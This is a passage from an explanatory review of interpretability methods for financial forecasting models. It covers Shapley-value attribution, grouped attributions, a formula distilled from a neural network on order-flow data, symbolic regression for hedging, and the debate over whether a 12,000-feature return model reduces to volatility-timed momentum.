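Suppose a model has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are always equal, perhaps because a fund has bought the same data from two vendors. Both are now 1, and both average zero. Here are three possible models and the shares they produce:

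| Model | Forecast | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| $2x_1 - x_2$ | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the models make the same forecasts, and no test on market data can tell them apart. Which model training produces may depend on the random numbers it starts from. Yet someone reading the shares would conclude from one model that $x_2$ is useless, from another that it matters as much as $x_1$, and from the third that it pushes the forecast down.

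These are marginal Shapley values, the usual kind, in which the software replaces the missing inputs without regard to the ones it keeps. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) notes that in a linear model they follow the coefficients alone. To calculate them, the software has to run the model on cases that never occur, such as $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. Real inputs are seldom exact copies, but the same problem arises with any that move closely together. If a program takes the best bid from one moment and the best ask from another, it can easily create an order book in which buyers offer more than sellers demand. The training data contained no such books, so the model's output on them is poor evidence of what it learned from real ones. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and co-workers deliberately exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated illegally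 on real cases but not on the artificial ones, which made the explanations look fair.

### Conditional values and groups

Conditional Shapley values avoid impossible cases by replacing missing inputs only with values that fit the known ones. If $x_1$ is 1, then $x_2$ must be 1 as well, so either input alone is enough to produce the full forecast. Each input therefore gets half the credit in all three models, even the one that ignores $x_2$. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends the marginal version for explaining a model and the conditional version for exploring relationships in the data. Someone who wants to know what a trading model computes is therefore better off with the marginal version, even though it uses impossible order books.

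*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also describes conditional values as much harder to estimate than marginal ones. Conditional values require knowing how every subset of the inputs relates to the rest, which for 40 inputs again means about a trillion relations. A common shortcut, according to *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023), is to assume that the inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Returns and trade sizes fit this assumption poorly because they take extreme values far more often than a normal distribution predicts. Software such as *shapr* (2025) makes conditional values easier to calculate, but the explanation still depends on a second statistical model, which can also be wrong.

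Duplicate inputs are a problem for conditional shares too. Adding an exact copy of buying pressure to the toy model's inputs, without changing any forecast, changes the shares to 1.5 for each copy and −2 for the price move. Buying pressure now has a total of 3 instead of 2.5, and the price move looks more harmful. Kumar and colleagues derive this effect in general and discuss a proposal to remove it by specifying which inputs cause which, but the shares then depend on those causal assumptions.

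A simpler remedy is to put inputs that move together into one group and give the group a single share. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ form a group, its share is 1 in all three models, and the software doesn't have to divide it between them. Grouping also reduces computation, since sorting the 40 lagged inputs into six groups leaves only 64 subsets to evaluate.

Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, automate the grouping for time series. Their financial example is a network that forecasts the next day's return on the S&P 500 index from 20 days of 11 series, or 220 numbers. The method first groups series that depend on each other, including in nonlinear ways. It then cuts each group's 20 days into segments wherever the behaviour of the data seems to change, and calculates a Shapley value for each segment of each group. Across four datasets, this reduced the number of units to explain by 97 per cent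 on average. On electricity data, explaining a forecast took about half a second at the largest computing budget they tried, compared with two seconds for a method that scores each time step separately. The method also did best at recovering patterns planted in artificial data. However, they warn that those patterns had the same group-and-segment form as the method's units.

In the S&P 500 results, for example, the 10- and 20-day moving averages over the last seven days of the window had the largest share of the forecast for 29 April 2022, when the index fell by 3.63 per cent. Their share was −0.9 percentage points. The dollar and oil had −0.6 and gold +0.5. Kim and Park contrast this with a calm day, on which recent prices mattered more, and infer that the model's sources of information shifted. Two days are weak evidence for this, especially as the moving averages ranked first on both,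 with nearly the same share.

A group's share also gives no information about the individual inputs in it, and a person or a procedure has to choose the groups. The automatic procedure grouped the index's opening, lowest and closing prices but left the day's highest price in a group of its own. All four prices move almost in step, so the problem of dividing credit between near-copies remained.

### What attribution has found in models of stock returns

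To rank inputs across a whole model, researchers usually take the absolute value of each share, so that positive and negative shares don't cancel, and average it over many forecasts. *Foreign Signal Radar* (2025), for example, does this to compare foreign market signals in daily forecasts for stocks such as Apple. The ranking reflects how far an input moves the forecasts, but not whether it improves them.

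Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Factor Decomposition for Decision Intelligence in Large-Scale Financial Markets*, studied 3,632 Chinese stocks from 2009 to 2019. Their tree model used 13 inputs to forecast whether a stock would beat the median return over a month, and they tested it on 55 months from December 2014. Its AUC was 0.547, which means that it ranked a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser 54.7 per cent of the time. They compared the SHAP shares with what happened when they removed inputs and retrained the model:

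| Inputs | Share of total SHAP | Fall in AUC when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum (past 3, 6 and 12 months' returns) | 27.2% | 0.0032 |
| Turnover (trading relative to shares in issue) | 16.5% | 0.0037 |
| Company size | 16.4% | 0.0092 |
| Profitability | 14.7% | 0.0051 |
| Valuation ratios | 10.7% | −0.0009 |
| Volatility | 7.8% | −0.0004 |
| Latest month's return | 6.5% | 0.0015 |

Turnover was the highest-ranked single input, narrowly ahead of size, with 12-month momentum next. But removing size hurt the model much more than removing turnover. Han and colleagues explain that momentum and volatility can partly replace turnover, while nothing can replace size. An input can therefore account for a large share of a model's forecast even if the model would do nearly as well without it.

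Their headline figure, that "behavioral" inputs account for 58.2 per cent of the total, needs some care because six of the 13 inputs are in that category. Their data also exclude companies that had left the stock exchange, which they argue can affect only the level of returns, not the ranking. It could affect both, because companies do not leave the exchange at random.

Demirbaga and Xu used far more inputs, 209 company characteristics, for American stocks from 1957 to 2022. In their two tree-based models, the highest-ranked inputs came from past prices, such as 12-month momentum and how close a stock was to its highest price of the past year. In a neural network and a nearest-neighbour model, which forecasts from the most similar past cases, the highest-ranked inputs were mostly facts about the company and its shares, such as revenue growth, age and the amount of short selling. Demirbaga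 and Xu favour the tree models because they forecast better.

One of their results may be an example of the problem with overlapping inputs. In the larger tree model, high 12-month momentum raised the forecast and high 6-month momentum lowered it, which contradicts the classic finding that both precede higher returns. They interpret this as a medium-term reversal in prices. But the last six months are part of the last twelve, so the opposite signs could also be like the 2 and −1 in the model $2x_1 - x_2$.

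Liang and colleagues also found that two models can rely on different inputs, even when both use the same data and only 18 inputs. Both models made trades that would profit if a stock that had drifted away from what broad market factors imply drifted back. They traded 346 large American stocks from 2006 to 2024, and they output portfolio weights, not forecasts of returns. The tree model's weights depended mainly on the size of the current drift and the level to which it usually returns. The neural network's weights depended mainly on the stock's turnover and the drift's volatility and current size.

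They then estimated how much each input contributed to the portfolio's Sharpe ratio. In the network, 13 inputs contributed positively before trading costs but only six did after costs, because some signals caused a lot of trading. Strengthening the helpful inputs and weakening the harmful ones, using only earlier data and without retraining, raised the network's Sharpe ratio after costs from 0.58 to 0.83. The contributions therefore contained some usable information, but they were noisy. Between 7 and 10 per cent of the yearly figures were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about 5 per cent.

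Overall, the studies suggest that past prices and trading activity matter more than company accounts. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026) reports that Goswami and Uddin found the same in research on 166 characteristics. It also describes work by Jenett and co-workers on property investment trusts, in which the important inputs changed between the financial crisis, the years of low interest rates and the pandemic. A ranking averaged over decades can hide such changes.

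Attribution is perhaps most valuable when it shows that a model has learned the wrong thing. *Modern Portfolio Theory in the Crypto-Wilderness* (2026) examined a model that forecast returns on cryptocurrency accounts. The calendar month moved its forecasts by 11.4 percentage points on average, exposure to the overall market by 2.7, and every other input by less than 1. The model had mostly learned which past months were good for cryptocurrencies rather than which accounts invested well.

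### An attribution is not a cause

All these shares describe how the models make forecasts, not what moves the market. In Han and colleagues' model, high turnover raised the forecast, but they cite earlier research on Chinese stocks, by Chen, Chao and Wu, that found high turnover lowers later returns. The SHAP values cannot show what effect, if any, heavy trading itself has on prices. To find out, a researcher would need an event that changed turnover for some stocks but was unrelated to their prospects, such as a trading rule that applied to only part of the market.

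People easily forget this when a ranking looks familiar. Kumar and colleagues cite a survey in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP results but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for use. They also describe a company where managers declared a model useful because its most important inputs matched their intuition.

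## From a neural network to a short formula

SHAP values divide a single forecast among the model's inputs, but they cannot produce the next forecast. In a September 2026 study, Naviglio and Lillo looked for regular shapes in the SHAP values of a trained network, wrote those shapes as a formula, and tested the formula against the network. The formula forecast returns better on most of their stocks.

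### Ten stocks and two models

Five of the ten NASDAQ stocks in Naviglio and Lillo's June 2024 sample are large-tick stocks: Bank of America, Intel, Cisco, Comcast and Pfizer. A tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change, here one cent, and the spread of a large-tick stock is nearly always one tick. The other five, Amazon, Apple, Gilead, Tesla and Nvidia, are small-tick stocks, with average spreads of 1.7 to 6.3 ticks. Trades move the price more often in small-tick stocks. In early 2013, 8 per cent of trades in Microsoft, a large-tick stock, changed the mid-price, compared with 69 per cent in Apple, according to Taranto, Bormetti and colleagues' *Linear models for the impact of order flow on prices I. Propagators* (2016).

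Naviglio and Lillo merged trades with the same direction and timestamp, and dropped the first and last half hour of each day. They then fitted the VAR and the network described earlier to the first half of the sample and tested them on the second half. They used the same network design for every stock.

### From SHAP values to shapes

Naviglio and Lillo first averaged the absolute SHAP values at each lag. The latest trade had by far the highest average for both kinds of stock and both forecasts, so they could concentrate on two of the 40 inputs, the latest return and the latest signed volume.

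They then plotted the network's average forecast against the latest signed volume, with separate curves for when the price had just risen, fallen or stayed the same. The forecast return jumped from negative to positive as the latest trade went from a sale to a purchase. It levelled off as purchases grew larger, so a very large purchase raised the forecast little more than a large one. The effect was strongest when the price had not moved.

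Such a pattern could be an artifact of the network, so they repeated the plots with actual returns instead of the forecasts. The main shapes were the same, but the match was imperfect, especially for large-tick stocks, where the contrast between earlier rises and earlier falls was sharper in the network's forecasts than in the actual returns. The same plots for the VAR were nearly straight lines.

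Finally, they used SHAP values to divide the pattern between the two inputs, the latest volume and the latest return. The volume's share depended almost entirely on the volume itself, but the sign of the return's share depended on whether a buyer or a seller had started the latest trade. The return's share was positive after a purchase that left the price unchanged and tended to be negative after a purchase that moved it. For sales, the signs were reversed. A return of zero therefore still contributed to the forecast, because the network had learned that the price tends to rise after a purchase that has not yet moved it.

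### The formula

Naviglio and Lillo turned these shapes into the following equation for the forecast return:

$$\hat r_t = \alpha + A_v \tanh(\beta v_{t-1}) + \operatorname{sign}(v_{t-1})\,\bigl[A - B\tanh(\lambda |r_{t-1}|)\bigr]$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that is steep around zero and flattens out at −1 and +1. The sign is +1 if the latest trade was a purchase and −1 if it was a sale, and $\alpha$ is a constant.

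The term with $A_v$ is the effect of buying or selling pressure. A purchase pushes the forecast up and a sale pushes it down, but never by more than $A_v$, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the effect levels off. The term in brackets corrects for the previous price move. If the price did not move, the correction adds $A$ in the direction of the latest trade. The larger the previous move, up or down, the smaller the correction, and eventually it changes sign.

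It does so when $\tanh(\lambda|r|)$ equals $A/B$, which gives the threshold

$$|r|^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\operatorname{arctanh}\!\left(\frac{A}{B}\right)$$

With the made-up values $A = 1$, $B = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the threshold is about 0.55. The whole forecast changes sign later, because the pressure term still points in the direction of the trade. Here is what happens after a large purchase if the pressure term is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is zero:

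| Size of previous price move | Correction | Whole forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.52 | −0.02 |
| 2 | −0.93 | −0.43 |

If the pressure term were 1 or more, the forecast would weaken but never reverse. The network's average behavior was closer to this, since after a purchase it forecast a positive return for most sizes of the previous move.

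The fitted numbers need careful reading for two reasons. First, the fitting procedure that Naviglio and Lillo describe keeps $B$ larger than $A$, so the correction must change sign at some point. The existence of a threshold is therefore an assumption, although its location among ordinary price moves would be a finding. Second, $A_v$ and $A$ can be hard to tell apart, because only their sum affects the forecast once a trade is large enough for the first tanh to reach its ceiling. Swapping the 0.5 and the 1 in the example leaves every number in the last column unchanged, but moves the correction's threshold from 0.55 to 0.26. The point at which the whole forecast reverses stays at about 0.97, so it is safer to interpret.

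### The results

The return equation has six fitted numbers, and a second equation of the same form, with its own six, forecasts signed volume. Naviglio and Lillo estimated them from actual returns and volumes in the training half. These are the out-of-sample $R^2$ values for returns, in per cent:

| Stock | VAR, 20 lags | Network, 20 lags | Formula, 1 lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 4.94 | 5.91 | 9.34 |
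| Intel | 8.14 | 12.17 | 10.65 |
| Cisco | 7.64 | 9.82 | 11.56 |
| Comcast | 6.04 | 8.59 | 10.20 |
| Pfizer | 3.56 | 3.67 | 8.45 |
| Amazon | 2.46 | 3.41 | 5.28 |
| Apple | 6.43 | 9.51 | 8.58 |
| Gilead | 4.99 | 4.29 | 7.23 |
| Tesla | 4.33 | 9.06 | 8.26 |
| Nvidia | 1.66 | 4.54 | 4.98 |

Although the formula uses only the latest trade, it beats the VAR on all ten stocks and the network on all but Intel, Apple and Tesla. The averages are 5.0 per cent for the VAR, 7.1 for the network and 8.5 for the formula. For signed volume, the formula again beats the VAR on every stock. It beats the network on seven, ties with it on Tesla and loses to it on Gilead and Nvidia.

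A longer version of the formula applies the same shapes to each of the last 20 trades, with weights that shrink by a constant factor from one trade to the next. It raises the $R^2$ by at most 0.12 percentage points for returns. For signed volume, it raises the $R^2$ by as much as 1.7 points and beats the network on all ten stocks. Older trades plausibly matter more for signed volume because, as Taranto and colleagues explain, investors split large orders into many small trades, so buying tends to follow buying for a long time.

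Naviglio and Lillo also measured the immediate effect of each trade, which none of these forecasts include. The part of a trade that the network had not predicted accounted for 16 per cent of the remaining variation in returns for large-tick stocks and 18 per cent for small-tick ones. This fit relates trades to returns in the same interval, and it accounts for about twice as much of the variation as the network's forecasts do. The fitted curve also rises steeply around zero and then flattens.

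### Whether the network was a strong opponent

Naviglio and Lillo conclude that much of the network's advantage comes from a few simple mechanisms. The best evidence is from the three stocks on which the formula did worse than the network, where it still recovered a large part of the network's lead over the VAR: 62 per cent on Intel, 70 per cent on Apple and 83 per cent on Tesla.

The cases where the formula outscores the network are weaker evidence about the network. A network of this size is flexible enough to imitate the formula closely, so a well-trained one should score at least about as high. On Pfizer the network scored 3.67 per cent and the formula 8.45 per cent, so the network had failed to learn most of what the formula captures. The formula therefore can't be a good description of that network, though it may well be a good description of trading in Pfizer shares.

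Other results also suggest that the network could have performed better. It did worse than the VAR on Gilead's returns, and on signed volume for Bank of America, Cisco and Pfizer. Its test scores also rose and fell erratically as Naviglio and Lillo varied the number of lags, which they attribute to noise in the older inputs. They don't report using early stopping, which ends training when performance on held-back data stops improving, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. Both are common precautions against overfitting. *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2026) finds that even a shallow network beat a standard linear model of volatility, and suggests these two precautions as a possible reason.

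The network also had only 40 inputs. DeepLOB, the order-book network mentioned earlier, reads 4,000 numbers, from 100 snapshots of the book with 40 values each. *Event History Over Scale* (2026) compares DeepLOB with a network that reads the last 128 events in the order book and has only 7,203 fitted numbers, slightly fewer than Naviglio and Lillo's. A formula that matches a network with 40 inputs might perform much worse than models like these. Naviglio and Lillo suggest adding the queues at the best quotes and the depth of the book as inputs.

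### What they had seen before writing the formula

The six numbers in the return equation come from the training half alone, but the choice of shapes was not fully independent of the test half. Naviglio and Lillo singled out the latest trade using SHAP values averaged over all observations for each stock, not only those in the training half. They also used test scores to decide that 20 lags were enough for the VAR and the network.

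This probably had little effect on the comparison with the VAR, because the formula leads by more than two percentage points on every stock, and one smooth shape shared by ten stocks can't fit much noise. The formula's smaller leads over the network, such as 4.98 against 4.54 per cent on Nvidia, are more open to doubt. Running the formula unchanged on trades from July 2024 would be an easy check.

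They also removed observations outside the middle 99 per cent of the data. This helps every model, so it need not favour the formula, but a trader can't know in advance that the next return will be extreme. The scores therefore describe ordinary trades better than extreme ones.

### What the network added

Naviglio and Lillo argue that training a network is useful even if plain averages of the data show the same shapes, because the averages show only the combined effect of volume and the return. If the forecast after a purchase is higher when the price has not moved, for example, the average doesn't establish whether volume has a stronger effect in that case or the return makes a separate contribution. The SHAP values assign nearly all of the difference to the return, and the formula divides it the same way.

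However, the division is partly a convention, because Shapley values always split an interaction equally between the inputs involved. A better reason to use the network is that it accounts for the 38 other inputs, whereas a plain average mixes the effect of the latest trade with those of the earlier trades that usually accompany it. Yet the one-lag formula also omits those inputs and still forecasts well.

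Earlier research had also come close to the same rule. Taranto and colleagues, a group that included Lillo, studied 50 heavily traded American stocks from February to April 2013. They sorted trades by whether the mid-price changed before the next trade, and calculated how the direction of one trade was related to the direction of later ones. In Microsoft, later trades tended to go in the same direction as a trade that left the price unchanged and in the opposite direction to one that changed it, so simple correlations had already shown the formula's continuation and reversal. In Apple, trading tended to continue in the same direction in both cases. For small-tick stocks, the gradual weakening as the previous move gets larger therefore goes beyond the earlier result.

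Patzelt and Bouchaud (2017), in *Nonlinear price impact from linear models*, took models that were linear in the directions of trades and added a label for whether each trade had changed the price. The labelled models reproduced most of the curvature in the relation between order flow and returns over the same 50 trades. These are same-interval fits rather than forecasts, because the label is known only after the trade. A forecast could still use the label of the latest trade, which is already known. For example, a linear regression could have two inputs, the direction of the latest trade and the same direction set to zero unless that trade changed the price. This regression would be about as easy to read as the VAR and would probably be much harder for the formula to beat. Naviglio and Lillo's results don't include this comparison.

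Their test half covers only the two weeks or so after the training half, and they say that the formula needs testing on longer periods, more stocks and different market conditions. The 2013 correlations in the older work make the short sample less of a worry, because they suggest that at least the reversal in large-tick stocks is not specific to June 2024. But these correlations are no reason to expect the fitted numbers to stay the same.

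### Surrogate trees and symbolic regression

Naviglio and Lillo took only the shape of their formula from the network and fitted it to actual returns, so it is not a surrogate model like LIME's. Decision trees are a popular choice for surrogates that imitate a whole black box. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists TREPAN, a 1995 method for extracting trees from neural networks, as an early example. It also describes Vidal and Schiffer's proof that any random forest can be reproduced exactly by a single tree, though even the smallest such tree may be too large to read. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) compares approximate alternatives, such as training a new tree on the forest's predictions or choosing one of its existing trees to represent the rest.

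Researchers usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that it reproduces. This can be misleading in finance, where a complex model's advantage is often small. For Bank of America, the VAR's $R^2$ is 84 per cent of the network's. If the network had made the best possible use of its inputs, a surrogate with a fidelity of 84 per cent could forecast no better than the VAR, despite looking like a good copy. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found that surrogates with high fidelity often missed the gains that distinguished a network from simpler models, and that several forecast worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

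Symbolic regression produces a formula instead of a tree. A program combines operations such as addition, multiplication, logarithms and powers into candidate formulas, keeps the ones that fit well for their length, and alters and recombines them to make new candidates. It can fit formulas to a network's outputs or directly to market data. *Discovering parametrizations of implied volatility with symbolic regression* (2026) used market data. Implied volatility is the volatility that makes a standard option formula match an option's market price, and traders need a curve that describes how it varies from one option to another. Sixteen runs produced many formulas with a better balance of simplicity and fit than SVI, an established formula for that curve. *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery* (2026) surveys similar searches for formulas that rank stocks. A search through many candidates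 may find one that fits by luck. Some models need no search because the simple rule can be derived mathematically, as with random-feature models that reduce to an average.

In *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, Zernikov (2026) used symbolic regression on a network that hedges options, a task related to forecasting but distinct from it. The trader owns a call option on the S&P 500 index, which gains value when the index rises, and hedges it by betting against the index. Zernikov trained networks to avoid daily losses and tested them on each year from 2015 to 2023. The networks' hedges were usually smaller than those given by the standard Black–Scholes formula. This makes economic sense because implied volatility tends to rise when the index falls, which cushions the fall in the option's price.

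Symbolic regression then looked for a short expression for the difference between the network's hedge and the standard one. For 2016 it gave

$$\text{hedge} = \text{Black–Scholes hedge} + \sigma\,(e^{m} - 2.949)$$

with the result kept between 0 and 1. Here $\sigma$ is implied volatility and $m$ is roughly the index level divided by the price at which the option lets its owner buy. If $m$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 20 per cent, the correction is −0.046, so a standard hedge of 0.50 falls to about 0.45.

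The formulas' hedges had an average correlation of 0.995 with the networks' hedges in the test years, but a high correlation is expected because both start from roughly the same Black–Scholes number. The average gap between formula and network was 0.021, more than a third of the average correction of 0.055. The formulas still did slightly better than the networks in trading. On the measure the networks were trained to maximise, the formulas significantly beat Black–Scholes in six of the nine years and lost in one, while the networks won in five and lost in one. None of these results include trading costs.

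Both had their losing year in 2022. On the worst days of that year, implied volatility did not rise enough to offset the losses on the calls, so a smaller hedge was the wrong choice. The formula makes this weakness easy to see because it shows how far the hedge falls below the standard one. Recognising such a year in advance is harder, and a switching rule that Zernikov tried for 2022 did not remove the failure.

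## When a complex forecast turns out to follow a simple rule

Naviglio and Lillo got their formula by inspecting a trained network, but for some models, mathematics alone can show which simple rule the forecasts resemble. The best-known example is a model of the American stock market with 12,000 fitted coefficients. Its designers present it as evidence that complex models forecast returns better than simple ones, but critics reply that its forecasts are little more than an average of the past year's returns.

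### 12,000 features from 15 predictors

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) argue that simple models make returns look much less predictable than they are, and that a model can do better when it has more coefficients than observations. Statistics textbooks instead advise using as few coefficients as possible. They tested their claim on the monthly returns of the American market from 1926 to 2020. Their 15 predictors were the market's return in the previous month and 14 variables from Welch and Goyal's study, such as the dividend-price ratio, inflation and the Treasury bill rate.

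They expanded the 15 predictors into random Fourier features. Each pair of features has the form

$$\sin(2\,\omega\cdot x), \qquad \cos(2\,\omega\cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the list of the month's 15 predictors and $\omega$ a list of 15 weights that the computer draws at random. The product $\omega\cdot x$ is the weighted sum of the predictors. With 6,000 draws of $\omega$ there are 12,000 features. Training never changes the random weights. It fits only one coefficient per feature, so the model amounts to a neural network with a random first layer.

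The coefficients $\beta$ minimise

$$\frac{1}{12}\sum_{t}\left(r_{t+1} - S_t\cdot\beta\right)^2 + z\sum_j \beta_j^2$$

where $S_t$ is the list of features in month $t$ and $r_{t+1}$ the return in the following month. The first term is the average squared error over the latest 12 months, the only data the model is fitted to. The second is the ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero, more strongly for larger $z$. Twelve returns can't determine 12,000 coefficients, and infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the 12 returns perfectly. Even with a penalty close to zero, a version known as ridgeless regression, the procedure still selects one of these sets, the one with the smallest sum of squares.

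Each month the investor takes a position in the market proportional to the forecast, betting against the market when the forecast is negative. *The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025), a set of slides on this research, reports an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4 for the strategy. To check that the profit does not come only from owning stocks, the researchers regressed the strategy's returns on the market's. The constant in that regression, called alpha, is the average return that holding the market does not account for. Its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, was 2.9, above the usual significance threshold of about 2. The Sharpe ratio rose with the number of features, P, and Kelly advises analysts to "Use the largest P you can compute".

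### Why extra features need not cause overfitting

Suppose a model is trained on a single month, in which the market returned 3 per cent. If the model has one feature and its value that month was 1, the coefficient must be 3. If the model has 100 features that all equalled 1, the smallest coefficients that fit are 0.03 each.

Now suppose each feature in the next month is randomly 1 or −1. The one-feature model forecasts either 3 or −3 per cent. In the 100-feature model, most of the contributions cancel, so the forecast is typically about 0.3 per cent from zero. The extra features bring the forecast closer to zero, although both models fit the training month perfectly. This is why Kelly finds that the strategy is most erratic when there are about as many features as observations (12 in that study) and becomes steadier as the number of features grows.

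The example also illustrates the critics' main point. If every feature equals 1 again next month, both models forecast 3 per cent. The large model therefore repeats the old return when the new month resembles the training month and forecasts close to zero when it doesn't.

### A weighted average of the last 12 returns

Stefan Nagel, an economist at the University of Chicago, works this out for the full model in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025). He starts from the fact that when there are more features than observations, the forecast is a weighted combination of the training returns. The weight on each month's return depends on how similar that month's features are to the current month's.

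The similarity of two months comes from multiplying their features together and adding up the products. Because $\cos a\cos b+\sin a\sin b=\cos(a-b)$, each sine and cosine pair depends only on the difference between the two months' predictors. Averaged over many random weights, the result approaches

$$k = e^{-2d^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two lists of 15 predictors. This function is a Gaussian kernel, and it needs no random features at all. Two months at a distance of 0.5 have a similarity of 0.61, and two months at a distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.14. The final weights also include a correction for training months that resemble each other.

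With decades of training data, such a model could find earlier periods when interest rates and dividends were similar to today's, and average the returns that followed. With only 12 months of data, the most similar month is nearly always the latest one, because variables like the dividend-price ratio move slowly. The forecast therefore gives the most weight to the most recent returns. This makes it a momentum rule, since it is high after the market has risen and low after it has fallen.

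The weights also depend on how much the predictors fluctuate. If they become twice as volatile, a typical distance of 0.5 becomes 1 and the similarity drops from 0.61 to 0.14. The forecast shrinks, and so does the investor's position. Nagel combines the two effects in a rule he calls volatility-timed momentum:

$$\hat r_{t+1} = \frac{0.05}{\sigma_x^2}\sum_{k=0}^{11}\frac{12-k}{78}\,r_{t-k}$$

Here $\sigma_x^2$ is the average variance of the 15 predictors over the past 12 months, and doubling it halves the position. The 0.05 is a scaling constant that has no effect on the t-statistics. The weights fall from 12/78, or 15.4 per cent, for the newest month ($k=0$) to 1/78, or 1.3 per cent, for the oldest ($k=11$). A market gain of 2 per cent therefore adds 0.31 percentage points to the weighted average if it happened last month, but 0.03 if it happened at the start of the window.

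One step in this argument rests on numerical results, not a proof. Malamud and colleagues divide each feature by its standard deviation within the 12 months, and Fallahgoul (2025) proves in *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance* that this standardization replaces the Gaussian kernel with one that depends on the training data. Nagel found that a slightly shifted version of the kernel still matches the model. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.93 with the model's forecasts, and its weights on the latest return had a correlation of 0.99 with the model's weights.

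To see how much of the profit the rule accounts for, Nagel added it to the alpha regression:

$$R^{\text{model}}_t = \alpha + b\,R^{\text{market}}_t + c\,R^{\text{rule}}_t + e_t$$

Without the rule, alpha's t-statistic was 2.42, slightly below the original figure because he did not scale returns by their volatility. With the rule, alpha fell by about two-thirds and its t-statistic fell to 0.95. With the shifted kernel instead, alpha was practically zero.

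Malamud and colleagues noticed that the strategy tends to reduce its holdings before recessions, and they took this as something the model had learned. Nagel's rule also accounts for this pattern. It reduces holdings before recessions too, because it cuts the position whenever the predictors become volatile.

### Learning momentum or imposing it

Nagel tested whether the model had learned from its training data that volatility-timed momentum was profitable. He added artificial noise to the returns so that gains tended to precede losses, then ran the model again. If it learned from the data, it should have stopped buying after gains. Instead, it made the same kind of forecasts as before and lost money, with a t-statistic for alpha of −1.84.

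Any method would struggle to detect a reversal in 12 months of this data, because the added noise has a standard deviation of 10 per cent a month, about twice that of the market. But a method that detected nothing should have roughly broken even, and this one systematically took positions in the wrong direction, as the kernel formula predicts.

The theory behind the model also gives some reason to doubt that it learned much. With ten features per observation, Malamud and colleagues' calibration implies a Sharpe ratio of about 0.05, a seventh of what perfect knowledge of the true relation would give. If the 0.05 is monthly, the annual ratio is about 0.17, less than half of what they report from real data.

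Nagel argues that this strategy's profits came from a momentum effect that happened to exist, mostly before the 1970s, and are not evidence that complexity helps. He does not conclude that complex models are useless for forecasting returns.

### Kelly and Malamud's reply

Kelly and Malamud (2025) respond to this and several other criticisms in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*. They maintain that the criticisms "ultimately have little bearing" on the original theory or results, but welcome them as a chance to study how complex models learn from small samples and the limits of that learning.

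They object to using Nagel's rule as a benchmark. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that volatility-timed momentum was not an existing strategy and that Nagel distilled it from the model's results after the fact. This is a fair reply to the claim that investors could have done without the model, since nobody was following the rule, but the rule may still describe what the model computes, since any explanation of a trained model comes after the fact. Hindsight would be a problem if Nagel had tried hundreds of rules and kept the best match, but he derived the form of this one from the model's mathematics.

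Kelly and Malamud also argue that rules based on the predictors' volatility summarise the model better. The simplest such rule doesn't use past returns and sets the market position in inverse proportion to the predictors' variance. Guo and colleagues calculate that it had a Sharpe ratio of 0.50 over 1931–2020 and an alpha with a t-statistic of 2.10. The momentum half of Nagel's rule may therefore matter less than the rule's name suggests.

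Both sides also tested the model on artificial predictors. Kelly and Malamud generated predictors that moved as slowly as the real ones but carried no information, and the model's performance disappeared, which would suggest that the real predictors contain something useful. Nagel points out that these artificial predictors had constant volatility, so they could not produce the volatility timing. He made his own by randomly flipping the sign of each unexpected movement in the real predictors while keeping its size. The model did nearly as well with these as with the real data, with a t-statistic of 2.16 compared with 2.42.

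Together, the results show that the model mainly uses the timing of its predictors' volatility and hardly uses the direction in which they move. Nagel admits that this timing could help predict future returns. The remaining disagreement is over whether the model learned to use it or had to because of how it was built, and the experiment with reversals favours the second view.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure performance. Different random weights produce slightly different models, and the original study calculated a Sharpe ratio for each of 1,000 draws and averaged the ratios. Jonathan Berk objected that nobody can earn an average of Sharpe ratios. When Daniel Buncic averaged the forecasts before calculating performance, the advantage of larger models disappeared. Nagel reports that Kelly and Malamud answer that averaging the forecasts of many small models effectively creates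 one large model, so Buncic was no longer comparing simple models with complex ones. They develop this idea as the virtue of "ensemble complexity". The dispute affects the claim that performance rises with the number of features, but not Nagel's explanation, because the draws hardly differ with 12,000 features.

### What remains when the penalty is large

Guo and colleagues propose an even simpler rule. They give the regression an intercept, a constant that the ridge penalty does not shrink, and the forecast becomes

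$$\hat r_{t+1} = \bar r + (S_t - \bar S)\cdot\hat\beta$$

where $\bar r$ and $\bar S$ are the averages of the return and the features over the training window. A heavier penalty pushes the coefficients $\hat\beta$ towards zero. Eventually the second term vanishes and only $\bar r$ remains. If the features have no real relation to returns, this is also the best outcome, and Guo and colleagues prove that the ideal penalty is then infinite.

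The "historical average" $\bar r$ covers only the past 12 months. A strategy that follows it buys after good years and sells after bad ones, so it is also a momentum strategy, with an equal weight of 8.3 per cent on each month.

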